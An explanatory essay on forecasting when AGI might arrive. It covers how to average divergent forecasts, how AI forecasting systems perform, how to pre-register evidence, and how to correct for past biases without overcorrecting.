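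Sometimes the best combined forecast is more extreme than the average of the individual forecasts. If two people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 70%, their combined evidence gives odds of (7/3)², or a chance of about 84%. If both read the same article, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. People who forecast AGI mostly look at the same few trends, so a plain average is usually safer.

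### When discussion doesn't bring people together

Discussion has done much less to settle disagreements about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for what it called an adversarial collaboration. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews concludes that the disagreement can't be due to a lack of information or exposure to other views, because participants had so much of both that they would have moved further. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a journal article about the limits of this kind of collaboration, presents the study.

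When opinions are this far apart, the result depends heavily on how they are averaged. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 1.7%. Reporting both groups' figures is more honest than choosing one average. Two people who disagree this much can still make progress by finding an event in the next year or two that they give different probabilities.

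### Use AI forecasters with care

AI systems can now supply extra forecasts cheaply. *Programming Prescience* (2026), an interview study of 15 people who build forecasting bots, describes quarterly tournaments in which the bots must answer without human help. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites Metaculus' results for a quarter in early 2025, titled "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots", when human professionals were well ahead.

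The gap has narrowed since then. According to *Save 2050* (2026), AI systems now consistently beat the public and roughly match active human forecasters, but still trail teams of top professionals. The paper estimates that a good forecast costs about one dollar. It also proposes a worldwide AI forecasting system, so its authors have a reason to present the technology favourably.

AI systems do much worse on scientific advances. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. When asked whether an advance would happen, the models were right about half the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 tended to say yes, while most of the others tended to say no.

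The models predicted dates poorly. Their median errors ranged from 4 months too late for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months too late for GPT-4o, and many of their predictions fell on the same few dates. They were better at picking which of four methods was behind an advance, which GPT-5.4 did correctly 79% of the time.

Subtracting those months from a model's next forecast would be a mistake. Every dated event had happened by March 2026, so the test left out advances that will take longer. If an advance is equally likely to come in any of the ten years from 2025 to 2034, a sensible median forecast is the end of 2029. But a test that includes only advances from the first year will make that forecast look about four years too late. The models may also be biased towards late dates, but this test can't separate the two explanations.

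People got 73% of yes-or-no answers right on 100 of the events, all about AI, while GPT-4o got 52.5% right. The people answered after the events had happened, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the result doesn't show how people would compare with today's best systems.

Someone using an AI forecaster should ask it both how likely AGI is to arrive by 2036 and how likely it is not to arrive by then. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. Agreement among several models should count for less than agreement among the same number of independent people, because the models have learned from much of the same text.

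### Write down what would change the number

A forecaster who decides in advance what would count as evidence can't reinterpret it later. In the example, METR's 80% time horizon would reach nearly 100 hours by the end of 2027 at the middle rate and about 8 hours at the slow rate. The forecaster could set a dividing line at 30 hours and estimate the chance of passing it as 95% in the fast case, 80% in the middle case and 5% in the slow case.

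After widening, the three cases have weights of 25%, 40% and 35%, so the overall chance of passing 30 hours is 57.5%. If the horizon passes it, the fast and middle cases gain weight and the forecaster's own estimate for AGI rises from 27% to 36%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 14%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is today's estimate, as it should be:

0.575 × 36% + 0.425 × 14% = 27%

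The written plan should also say what happens if METR stops measuring the horizon or its tasks become too easy.

Publishing a forecast removes any doubt about when the forecaster made it. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes an AI system called BRANCHUS, whose forecasts for the 2026 Nobel Prizes were posted before each announcement. For one shared prize, neither BRANCHUS nor any competitor listed both winners. The dated posts let readers check the misses as well as the successes.

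In 2036 the combined forecast of 22% will get a Brier score of 0.05 if AGI has not arrived and 0.61 if it has. Ten years is too long to wait for feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The 2027 time-horizon forecast would fit this plan and test part of the reasoning behind the 2036 forecast.

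### How a correction can make a forecast worse

In 2012 a reader of Armstrong and Sotala could easily have concluded that AI forecasters predict dates that are too early. Suppose this reader had expected an AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, then added ten years to offset the field's past optimism. An AI reached that level in 2025, so the correction would have increased the error from five years to fifteen.

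Raising a forecast because an earlier one was too low can also fail. The Hypermind forecasters' first MATH forecast was 37.6 percentage points too low. The Metaculus crowd's median forecast for the following year was 76.3%, which was already too high. Adding 37.6 points would have raised it to an impossible 114%, and making the same correction in log-odds would have raised it to 96%.

A correction can also count the same evidence twice. Davidson's base rate already allows for the decades in which researchers failed to build AGI, so lowering it further because early researchers were too optimistic would count those failures again. Forecasters may also have already learned from their errors. By the second year of Steinhardt's contest, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, so their first-year errors were a poor guide to their next ones.

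Forecasters can correct for a past bias when the process is stable and they have many independent cases. The students who expected to finish their theses in 34 days took 56 on average. Another student at the same university could reasonably multiply an estimate by 56/34, or about 1.6, because the task and the people are much the same.

A formula shows how much of an average error to subtract, provided that the process has not changed:

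share to subtract = τ² / (τ² + σ²/k)

Here τ is the typical size of a lasting bias, σ is the spread of individual errors, and k is the number of independent errors. Suppose past forecasts were ten years too early on average, with τ at 10 years and σ at 20 years. With 20 independent errors, the forecaster should correct for 83% of the average error, which moves the date about eight years later. If the 20 errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they count as only about two independent errors. The share then falls to 32%, and the date moves only about three years.

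For AGI forecasts, the right correction is closer to zero. Nobody has a large set of independent AGI forecasts that could have proved either too early or too late, and the methods of AI research have changed greatly since the first failed predictions. The errors in forecasts of recent benchmark results mostly come from one boom. They justify giving more weight to both very fast and very slow progress, but not moving every date earlier.

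### Look for the same biases on your own side

Forecasters can easily notice biases only in people who disagree with them. A believer in a singularity can accuse sceptics of exponential growth bias and forget to check a favourite scenario for the conjunction fallacy. Sceptics who accuse believers of wishful thinking can likewise forget how many experts have wrongly concluded that something was far off because they saw no way to do it. Either accusation may be correct, but correcting only for the other side's bias moves the forecast towards what the accuser already believed.

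Knowing about biases does little to prevent this. Chang and colleagues report that telling people about them is the least effective kind of training. Methods that change how people work do better, such as considering the opposite conclusion or answering the same question a second time.

A forecaster can also keep a list of every correction and its direction. If they all favour what the forecaster wanted to believe, it is worth asking someone who disagrees to suggest the next correction.
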